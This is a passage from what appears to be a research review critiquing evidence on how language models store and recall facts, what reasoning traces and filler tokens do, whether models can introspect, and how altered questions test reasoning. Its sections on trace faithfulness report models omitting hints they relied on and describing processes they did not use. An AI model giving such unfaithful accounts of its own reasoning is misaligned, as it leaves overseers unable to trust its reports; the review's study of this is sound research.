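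Calderon and colleagues put several limits on their claims. They compare recall failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but add that "we do not claim that LLMs implement human-like cognitive processes". They call page visits a "reasonable but imperfect proxy" for how often a fact appears in training. They write that the link between encoding and the benefit of thinking "does not, by itself, rule out inference". None of these limits concerns the step from two sets of scores to two stages inside the model, storage and access. In an August 2026 summary for Google Research, they make a claim about mechanism when they describe the strongest models' errors as increasingly coming from "knowledge that is stored and not reliably accessible".

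### Whether the source text gives the answer away

Passing a source-text task is evidence that a model has stored the fact only if the model can't work out the answer from the text it is given. WikiProfile's source texts are at least 30 words long and contain a good deal of information about their subject, so a model could plausibly infer the answer from them.

Calderon and colleagues always ended the source text before the answer. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to choose the facts, with instructions to avoid answers that a reader could guess. As an example of what to avoid, the instructions gave a sentence that places the airline Airlink in Johannesburg and then asks for the country, which anyone who has heard of Johannesburg could name. Three more prompts checked that the text allowed only one answer and that finding it took specific knowledge. About a third of the 33,709 candidates remained.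 The researchers also required a majority of responses to be correct, which makes it hard for a model to pass through lucky guesses that change from one response to the next.

These checks depend on a language model's judgement of what another model could guess, and they can let through items that are guessable. One prompt's example of a suitably difficult item is a text about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens. It says that people largely abandoned the stadium after the fourth century, and that after its refurbishment it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event the model has to name, the first modern Olympics. A model that had learned only that Athens hosted those games could complete the sentence without having stored anything about the stadium. Turning thinking off doesn't prevent this, because a model can combine two pieces of information in a single forward pass.

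The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so most of the source texts aren't enough for a weak model to infer the answer. But a stronger model has more related facts to draw on and is better at using them, so it may infer more of the answers. A more direct check would use facts that became true after a model's training ended. The model can't have stored those, so its pass rate would show how often the source text is enough. Another check would remove the subject's name and other identifying details, leaving only the general clues. If GPT-5 still often named the right bassist for an unnamed Scottish band, guessing would account for much of its score.

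Without such a control, it is unclear how much of the 95 to 98 per cent reflects storage. The correction may well be small, since names, dates and places are usually hard to infer. But it could be larger for rare facts, where a model is more likely to lack the fact and infer the answer from clues. The true gap in storage between popular and rare facts would then be wider than Calderon and colleagues report.

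### One strength instead of two stages

Even if every pass on a source-text task reflects a stored fact, the scores don't establish that storage and access are separate, because the unequal rules alone could produce much of the pattern. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from Calderon and colleagues.

Suppose that a model has the same probability p of passing any question about a fact, with or without the source text, and that passing one question has no effect on its chances with the others. There is then no difference between storage and access, only a single strength. The model encodes the fact unless it fails both source-text tasks, and knows it only if it passes all four questions:

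encoded = 1 − (1 − p)²

known = p⁴

| Pass rate p | Encoded | Known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 51% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 91% | 24% |
| 0.86 | 98.0% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 66% |
| 0.94 | 99.6% | 78% |

At a pass rate of 0.9, the model encodes 99 per cent of facts and knows 66 per cent, by the definitions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A third of the facts therefore count as stored but not recalled, although every question was equally easy. If popular facts have a pass rate of 0.94 and rare ones 0.86, the encoding scores differ by less than 2 points and the recall scores by 23. This is because the encoding score is close to its ceiling and barely changes with the pass rate, while the recall score magnifies the difference.

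The illustration is unrealistic in two ways. It treats a model's answers to different questions about a fact as independent, although they are correlated, especially when the questions are nearly identical. This exaggerates the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows, which would vanish if the answers always agreed. The illustration also overstates the encoding of rare facts, at 98 per cent compared with 90.7 per cent for GPT-5.

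A different calculation avoids both problems. Suppose that the strength of facts follows a bell curve, and that the model encodes every fact above one threshold and knows every fact above a second. The second is higher because questions without the source text are harder. Suppose also that popular and rare facts have the same thresholds and spread, and differ only in average strength. GPT-5's encoding scores then determine the two averages. If the thresholds are 1.4 standard deviations apart, GPT-5 should recall about 78 per cent of the popular facts it encodes and 52 per cent of the rare ones. Its actual scores were 77.8 and 52.9 per cent.

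The same method fits GPT-4.1 less well, predicting a recall gap of about 31 points when the actual gap was 19.5. Estimates from scores so close to 100 per cent are rough, and real strengths needn't follow a bell curve. Still, GPT-4.1 recalled rare facts better than a single strength would predict, so there is no extra loss of recall for the two-stage account to explain with a separate access problem.

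Several other findings also fit a single strength:

- The recall gap between popular and rare facts was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models, which encoded between 14 and 64 per cent of facts and so were far from the ceiling.
- Larger models seem to improve at encoding before they improve at recall, but among strong models the order reverses. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 7 points more than Gemini-2.5-Flash and knew 27 points more without thinking.
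- Less than 0.5 per cent of facts were known without thinking but not encoded. Such facts may seem rare because a model must store a fact before it can recall it, but in the calculation with independent answers they can never exceed 2.2 per cent, and in the one with two bars there are none.
- Thinking may raise every fact's strength a little. Facts between the two bars are then more likely to pass the higher one than facts that start below both.

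Chance may also explain part of the last finding. The team counts a fact as recovered if it fails without thinking and passes with thinking, but a fact near the pass mark can fail in one run and pass in another by luck. A second run without thinking would show how many facts recover this way. The team found that eight responses give stable overall percentages, but different facts could still pass each time.

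Calderon and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depend on the pass mark of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures accounted for more of the errors. This is reassuring about the pass mark, but it doesn't address the unequal rules. A stricter mark will usually lower a model's pass rate more when it has to pass four questions than when it has to pass one of two. They also found no significant difference in average performance between the two phrasings of a question. But a model can have the same average on both phrasings and fail on different facts in each, and the rule for knowledge would count both sets of failures against it.

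A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to both sides, for example by scoring one question with the source text against the same question without it. Some of the gap would probably remain. Of the facts GPT-5 encoded, it passed both questions about the object for 83 per cent and all four questions for about 65 per cent, so roughly half of its apparent recall failures come from adding the questions in the reverse direction. It failed at least one question about the object for the other 17 per cent, which suggests that the source text does help, though passing two questions is still a stricter requirement than passing one of two.

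This matters for a developer choosing whether to work on storage or access. Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains may depend less on scale, since the strongest models already encode almost every fact in the test. But if both scores depend on how strongly a model has learned each fact, an encoding score of 98 per cent means only that the model is close to the maximum on the easier test. More exposure to rare facts in training could still strengthen them and improve recall.

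A weaker version of their claim still holds. A wrong answer is poor evidence that the weights contain nothing useful, because a model often gives a fact it had missed after thinking or when asked a different question. The single-strength account is consistent with this, since a weakly learned fact is still in the weights. The two accounts differ on whether the model has a separate problem accessing what it has stored.

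### Looking for a second variable

Psychologists studying human memory have long faced the same problem. They often infer two mental systems from a dissociation, in which some factor affects one task much more than another, as popularity seems to affect recall more than encoding. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* points out that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one underlying variable. Many well-known dissociations depend on the assumption that scores rise linearly with whatever they measure, which fails when scores are near a ceiling.

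State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber devised, replaces it with a weaker one. It assumes only that each score never falls as the underlying variable rises. If one variable u determines both scores, then x = f(u) and y = g(u). Where both functions rise steadily, u can be eliminated:

y = g(f⁻¹(x))

This is also a rising function. A researcher can therefore plot one score against the other for many different conditions and check whether all the points could lie on a single rising curve. In the illustration with independent answers, the curve is

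known = (1 − √(1 − encoded))⁴

The curve is nearly flat at first and very steep at the end. This shape is consistent with a single variable, because the points don't need to fall on a straight line. Two conditions would count against a single variable if one scored higher on x and the other scored higher on y, by more than chance would explain. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* says such points "break the line". *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* adds that the assumption of steadily rising scores might be wrong instead.

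The test needs two scores and at least two factors that might affect them differently. *Interactions of working and long-term memory*, for example, compares people's accuracy on short lists, which should draw mainly on short-term memory, with their accuracy on long lists, which should draw mainly on long-term memory. The two factors are interference from earlier material and a delay that participants fill with a second task. *Opportunity for verbalization does not improve visual change detection performance* uses the same method to test whether people remember pictures with a single visual memory or with the help of words.

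Calderon and colleagues report scores that allow a rough version of this test, with popularity and choice of model as the two factors. The table lists the conditions in order of encoding score.

| Condition | Encoded | Recalled without thinking, of those encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, GPT-5 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| Rare facts, GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| Rare facts, Gemini-3-Flash | 94.5% | 63.3% |
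| Popular facts, GPT-5 | 98.4% | 77.8% |
| Popular facts, GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 78.7% |
| Popular facts, Gemini-3-Flash | 99.5% | 84.7% |

Both scores rise in every row, so all six points fit on one rising curve. The overall scores of the 13 models nearly fit one too. In the largest exception, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score for encoding facts was slightly higher than Gemini-3-Flash's, 97.5 per cent compared with 97.2, but its score for knowing them without thinking was 6.6 points lower. The difference in encoding is about six facts out of 2,150, which could easily be chance.

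This is weak evidence for a single strength. Popular facts score higher than rare ones on both measures in all three models, so the two groups never overlap and a rising curve can always connect them. The test can detect a second variable only if some factor changes one variable without a matching change in the other. Better models may be better at both storage and access, and popular facts may be easier to store and to reach. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how people recognise faces, explains that several variables can produce a single curve if they move together. So the published scores fit either a single strength or two stages.

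A stronger test would vary factors expected to affect the two scores differently. Researchers could train a small model on invented facts, some repeated many times in one fixed sentence and others appearing fewer times but in many different wordings. If the model did better on the repeated facts when completing sentences but better on the varied facts when answering questions, a single strength for each fact could not explain both results. The experiment would need enough facts to rule out chance and the same pass rule for both tests.

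Such a result would establish that at least two variables are involved, but they needn't be storage and access. One might be memory for an exact sequence of words and the other an association between a subject and an object, with each fact stored twice in different forms. To test access more directly, the researchers could continue training the model on questions about other invented facts, without mentioning the original ones. If its scores on the fixed-sentence facts then rose for questions but not for sentence completion, with both scores well below the maximum, the improvement would have to come from better use of what the weights already held, because the extra training would have supplied no information about those facts. This would be among the best evidence that scored answers alone could provide for facts that a model had stored but could not recall.

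## Reasoning traces as evidence of how an answer was reached

A reasoning trace is part of a language model's output, though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test the trace's role, some researchers replace it with other text and measure how the answers change. Others read the trace, or ask the model to explain its answer, and treat the text as a description of what happened inside the model.

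### Reasoning switched on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a varied set of short factual questions, and EntityQuestions, which fits names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" A model has the same weights in both settings, so any improvement has to come from how it uses them. The gain in pass@k from reasoning often grew with k, the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

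Breaking hard questions into steps in the trace can't account for most of the gain, because 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, as do the EntityQuestions templates. Gekhman and colleagues also found no sign that questions labelled as complex gained more than simple ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because there were few complex questions and the estimates for them were too uncertain to rule out no benefit for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

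### How pass@k rewards guessing

If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model can narrow the date of an event to 50 possible years but no further, and picks one at random each time it is asked. It will be right 2 per cent of the time, but it has an 87 per cent chance of giving the right year at least once in 100 tries.

| Equally likely answers | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
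|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Pass@k therefore rises with the variety of a model's answers as well as its knowledge. If a model with reasoning off always gives 2019, the wrong year, for Mary Engle Pennington's induction, its pass@100 on that question is zero. If writing a trace made the model less certain, so that it spread its guesses evenly over 50 years including the correct one, its pass@100 would rise to 87 per cent although it had recalled nothing.

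Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing four kinds of question with many possible answers: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a work, and whom someone is married to. This helps less when a few answers are very common, as is probably the case for music labels. A model that names one big label in 5 per cent of its answers has a 99 per cent chance of naming it at least once in 100 tries. SimpleQA-Verified also has questions about years, which are easier to guess. The team could estimate the effect of guessing by scoring the answers to each question against the right answer to a different question of the same kind.

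Guessing of this sort can't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy on a single answer rose too.

### Filler in place of the trace

The team ran its remaining experiments only on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model's accuracy on a single answer was higher when they replaced each trace with "Let me think." filler of the same length than when they turned reasoning off, at 26.2 per cent versus 20.6 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4 per cent versus 45.7 per cent on EntityQuestions.

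A model might do better with reasoning on simply because its training favoured that setting. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues kept reasoning on but supplied the phrase only once. Repeating the phrase consistently worked better, so the setting alone doesn't explain the result. They also tested filler of fixed lengths, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew, with some fluctuation, up to 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

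These tests show that the length of the filler affects accuracy across both datasets, not only in the Pennington example. The team calls this a "computational buffer" and concludes that the model uses the extra tokens to compute. That is possible, but training may instead have taught the model to answer more carefully after a trace of ordinary length than after one of three words. The filler also changes the position of the answer and how the model divides its attention over the prompt, which could affect accuracy too. The decline beyond 2,048 tokens doesn't show which explanation is right, since very long filler could crowd out useful information or be unlike anything in training.

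Filler never matched real traces across the full range of pass@k, and the team infers that the content of a trace must matter too. But the difference seems small for a single answer. With its own traces, the model scored 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions, on nearly the same questions, so most of the gap is probably at larger values of k. The model writes a different trace each time, whereas the filler varies only in length. Different traces tend to produce more varied answers, which raises pass@k even if no single answer is more likely to be right.

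### Filler in other models

Earlier researchers who replaced traces with dots found no benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report that this changed with recent large models, which can benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic and found large differences between them. Placing the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either of two tasks.

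Some results fit the idea that filler allows extra computation. Filler placed before the question gave Claude Opus 4.5 little or no benefit, as expected if the model uses filler to work on the question, because it can't work on a question it hasn't read yet. Other results suggest that filler can act as a cue. Lists of animals or fruit cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to almost zero, and the model produced long outputs instead of using the short answer format.

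The most informative test changed a model's internal processing. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B counting filler and no worked examples, its accuracy on multiplication rose from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. They then blocked the filler from receiving any information from the text before it, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. The model can't be using the filler to work out the answer if no information from the question reaches it, so they suggest that the benefit in this case may come from changes in attention or position.

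They also found that pass@k could be misleading. Rewarding Qwen3-235B for correct answers given after filler raised its pass@8 but hardly changed its accuracy on a single answer. They speculate that the filler lets the model explore several candidate answers at once, but acknowledge that more varied outputs would be enough to explain the result.

Brauer and colleagues found a case where filler does seem to hold useful computation. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these from 54 to about 72 per cent, and the activations at the filler positions often contained the age. To test whether the model used this information, the team paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then moved the filler's stored activations from one question to the other. The answer to the question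 they came from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time.

The two internal tests used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that meaningless text can improve answers through different processes. The term "computational buffer" fits the result in DeepSeek V3 but not the one in Qwen3-235B, and nobody has published a similar test of Gemini-2.5-Flash recalling a fact.

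Even the DeepSeek V3 result is limited evidence about recall. When the model gave wrong answers to sums that combined two facts, its activations often contained both facts but not their total. In those cases, it had recalled the facts and failed to add them. Recalling Pennington's year of induction requires no addition, so extra room for arithmetic wouldn't help.

*Think Fast* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and found that filler of any length had practically no effect. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models a little, which suggests that processing the question again was more useful to them than processing filler.

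### Facts in place of the trace

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that real traces often mention facts related to the question. They proposed that these facts make the answer easier to recall. They called this effect "factual priming", after a theory in psychology that thinking of one concept activates related concepts in memory.

They used a language model to extract a list of facts from each trace, then removed facts that only restated the question and statements that identified either the right answer or the model's own answer as the answer. They gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining list either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on. Each condition had a control of similar length, which was "Let me think." again with reasoning on and "There is no factual information in the context." with reasoning off.

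The facts did considerably better than the controls in both settings. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a much shorter list of facts worked as well as keeping the full trace. This is good evidence that the content of the text affects the answer, and the result with reasoning off shows that the effect doesn't depend on the reasoning setting.

The controls don't establish how the facts help. A sentence saying that information is lacking differs from a list of relevant facts in several ways. True facts about an unrelated subject would be a better comparison because they would show how much of the benefit depends on relevance. The filter also kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so the model could sometimes copy the answer. When the team removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear. Copying may explain the reduction,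 but the stricter filter also removed some relevant facts.

### The tenth king of Nepal

The team illustrates factual priming with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

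Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic example of priming. But the model could also have reached Birendra by elimination, if it had already learned that he was a king and detected that he was missing from the list. Or it could have continued a familiar sequence, because lists of kings in order are common in text. Removing the answer doesn't prevent either process, and it leaves a gap where the answer belongs.

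Changing the list could help to separate the three explanations. The table assumes that the researchers also remove the kings' numbers.

| Change to the list | If priming | If elimination | If continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the nine names | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Leave out the first five kings | Some benefit remains | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Give facts about the monarchy that name no kings | Some benefit remains | No benefit | No benefit |

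The model might use more than one of these processes, and it probably uses different ones for different questions. A list of an author's other books, for instance, has no obvious sequence to continue. All these tests need only the model's outputs, so researchers could run them without access to its weights.

### False facts and wrong answers

If facts in a trace help a model answer correctly, false ones might make a right answer less likely. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact using a version of Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

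Hard questions could lead to both false facts in the traces and wrong answers, so the team also compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that didn't, and left out questions the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that traces with false facts succeed less often.

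A slope below 1 can arise by chance even if false facts make no difference, because random error in the horizontal measurement flattens an ordinary fitted line. As an illustration, suppose that each question has a single true success rate for both kinds of trace. Suppose also that these rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that the researchers estimate each one from ten traces. The variance of the true rates is 0.09 and the average sampling variance is 0.016, so the expected slope is

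0.09 / (0.09 + 0.016) = 0.85

The team used at least ten traces, so the real flattening was probably smaller. The average difference between the two success rates for each question would be a safer measure than the slope.

Even a real difference wouldn't show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that leans towards the wrong author early in its trace will probably write false things about that author and then give the wrong name. To test for a cause, the researchers could insert a false fact into a trace, or correct one, and generate the answer again. The labels also have a weakness, because the checker was instructed to count a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way. The team checked 20 labels by hand and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample.

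The link between false facts and wrong answers may still be useful in practice. Keeping only traces whose facts all passed the check would raise expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. This works whether false facts cause wrong answers or only accompany them. However, a system that can search the web to check each fact could also search for the answer.

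### Reading a trace as an explanation

The model can't have found the year through the search it planned in the Pennington trace, because it had no search tool. Gekhman and colleagues often saw such plans but didn't treat them as descriptions of what the model did, so they needed replacement experiments.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a similar case in arithmetic. When asked how it had added two numbers, a Claude model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. Researchers had traced the model's computation and found that one path approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model's explanation correctly described how people add, and the model had probably learned it from text written by people. No one could have detected the mismatch from the outputs alone, because the sum was correct and the method the model described was valid.

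Outputs can sometimes show that an explanation is incomplete. If researchers add a hint to a question and the model reliably changes its answer to match, the hint has affected the answer, and a trace that never mentions it has left out part of the cause. Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which the models they tested revealed the hints they had relied on was often below 20 per cent, but much higher in some settings. A trace that does mention the hint isn't necessarily accurate, since a model could mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

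A trace can also continue after the model has in effect settled on an answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Boppana and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater*, which found that researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations long before it was apparent from the text. Much of the later text may contribute little to the answer.

Traces are more informative when a model needs them to do the task. Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 solve systems of equations in written steps, and each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. The text does seem to follow the computation there, though the result is an average over 500 examples of one task. A question with a one-word factual answer doesn't require written steps in the same way, so its trace is weaker evidence.

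Training can improve recall without visibly improving the reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to trivia questions, and its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. Its traces became slightly longer but didn't look consistently better reasoned. In many cases where training corrected an error, the right answer simply appeared earlier in the trace. Ma and Hewitt write that the model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately", and that the right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, whether or not people can follow it.

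### Asking a model about its own state

The addition case shows that a model can describe a process it didn't use, but some self-reports might still depend on the internal states they describe, which researchers call introspection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by changing the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they detected a change.

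The method begins with the difference between a model's activations for text about a concept, such as bread, and for neutral text. This difference is a list of numbers, v. During a later run, the researcher adds it to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Some Claude models reported an injection and named the concept. They sometimes did so before writing any text from which they could have inferred the concept, so the detection must have used information in the activations. Lindsey cautions that the model may have made up the rest of its account.

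One researcher tried to repeat this on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and had no successes in 400 trials. He tested two concepts, mainly at layer 84 of the model's 126, and counted a trial as a success only if the model detected the injection immediately, named the concept and stayed coherent. He tentatively concluded that the ability might depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a different result from the same model. Using 821 concepts, they found that it reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of coherent responses when they injected the concept at layer 30, but in only 4.3 per cent at layer 70. In 50 control trials without an injection, it never reported one. The failed replication had tried layers 70 to 100, so it missed the layers where the effect is strongest. Its stricter standard for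 success probably lowered the count too. The 400 failures are therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Lederman and Mahowald found reasons to doubt that models observe the content of an injected concept. Llama correctly named the concept in at most 12.9 per cent of coherent responses. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. A model that could partly observe an injected concept should make errors related to it, such as naming cake when the concept was bread. The researchers think the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. A correct guess may come from the injection itself, because adding a vector for bread also makes a model more likely to write "bread".

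An injection can also make a model more willing to claim unusual experiences. In 29 per cent of coherent responses at one setting, Qwen3-235B said it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all the detections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions another experiment in which a model detected injections better than chance in a task that didn't ask for "yes" or "no".

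A model may also detect an injection and deny it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the token probabilities of an open model, Qwen-32B, showed signs of detection even though its sampled answers were usually denials. Both the probabilities and the answers are outputs, but the answers alone would have suggested that the model had detected nothing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what it means for a model to detect an injection. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with altered activations. The three researchers added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models also frequently reported an injection in these trials, even when their instructions explained the difference. This suggests that the models can detect an unusual state but not whether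 the prompt or a change to their activations caused it.

The first of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection in a strong sense is that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. They applied this condition to an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt, such as when the prompt gives Rome as the capital of France. The models had to predict, from examples, how strongly their own activations favoured each answer. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models in every comparison. On one measure for Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57 per cent of the time and the model 48 per cent. The models' success is therefore no evidence that they observed a conflict between memory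 and prompt.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a related control, which tests whether a second model reading the same output does as well as the first. If it does, the first model could have produced its report without special access to its own states.

The second condition is that the model must represent something about its own states, not just react to them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The program could be very accurate, but few people would say it observes itself. Singh and colleagues think it will eventually take evidence about a model's internal organisation to settle whether the model meets this condition. Their standard is demanding, and they note that Lindsey and others use a definition that is easier to satisfy, based on what a model can do.

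### Accurate reports and their causes

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish the faithfulness of a self-report, meaning whether it is accurate, from its grounding, meaning whether it comes from the process it describes. They define introspection as requiring both.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented characters. For example, the model had to choose between washing machines for Gregor Samsa, a character with preferences about noise, price and three other features. The training examples showed the choices but not the preferences. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighted each feature. They had generated the preferences at random, so the model couldn't work out the answer from common sense.

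The model learned to follow the hidden preferences before it could accurately describe how it made its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report on itself. Good performance at the task was therefore weak evidence that the model could describe how it made its choices.

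To study grounding, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same data to learn the same new character, one on the earlier version of the model and the other on the later version. Both adapters chose well, but only the one on the later version reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the others.

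They also tested this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring performance on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This is fairly direct evidence that their choices and reports share a cause, which accuracy alone could not establish.

In the main comparison, every accurate adapter was attached to the later version of the model and every inaccurate one to the earlier version, so the underlying model's longer training might explain some of the difference. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single adapter. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an adapter with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

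## Altered questions: claims that models reason, memorise or match patterns

Researchers can also investigate how a language model reaches an answer by editing the question instead of the reasoning trace. They take a task the model does well, change a detail that shouldn't matter or a rule the task depends on, and compare accuracy before and after. Many interpret a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the model was reciting or matching patterns rather than reasoning.

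"It only matches patterns" and "it reasons" both describe the mechanism that produces a model's answers, so they need the same support, even though the first may sound more cautious. The pattern-matching claim is also hard to test unless a researcher specifies which patterns the model matches and which questions it should therefore get wrong. Otherwise, a sceptic can attribute any success on an altered question to a more abstract pattern.

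As with GPT-4's errors in counting letters, a drop in accuracy too large to be chance shows that the model either doesn't use a procedure that works equally well on the original and altered questions, or doesn't carry it out reliably. The drop doesn't show which of these is true, or what the model does instead.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was addition in bases other than 10. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten but the method is otherwise the same. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

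They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all now old models. Since a model might fail only because it hadn't understood the new rule, they paired each task with a simpler comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to name the number after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

The models usually beat chance under the new rules but did much worse than under the familiar ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules probably doesn't explain most of the drop in its scores.

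The altered tasks might simply be harder. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty, but they acknowledge that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Yet all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but it fits both a model that has learned a separate procedure for each base and one that uses a single procedure less reliably on unfamiliar material.

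GPT-4's accuracy also fell more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers grew longer. The team attributes this to memorisation. But there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can't have memorised every answer and seems more likely to have used a well-practised procedure.

Wu and colleagues conclude cautiously that the models rely "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the usual conditions, and they say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also describe a rival explanation for one of their results. When asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key, a model might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which would add a step to the altered task. They suggest that relying on this method might be a sign of overfitting, but note that musicians often use it.

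### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Other versions had extra clauses, which usually made the solution longer, or a statement irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of right answers for five of them.

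| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. When the names and numbers in the questions were changed, GPT-4o's score hardly moved and o1-mini's rose slightly, so these results provide little support for the hypothesis in the strongest models of the time.

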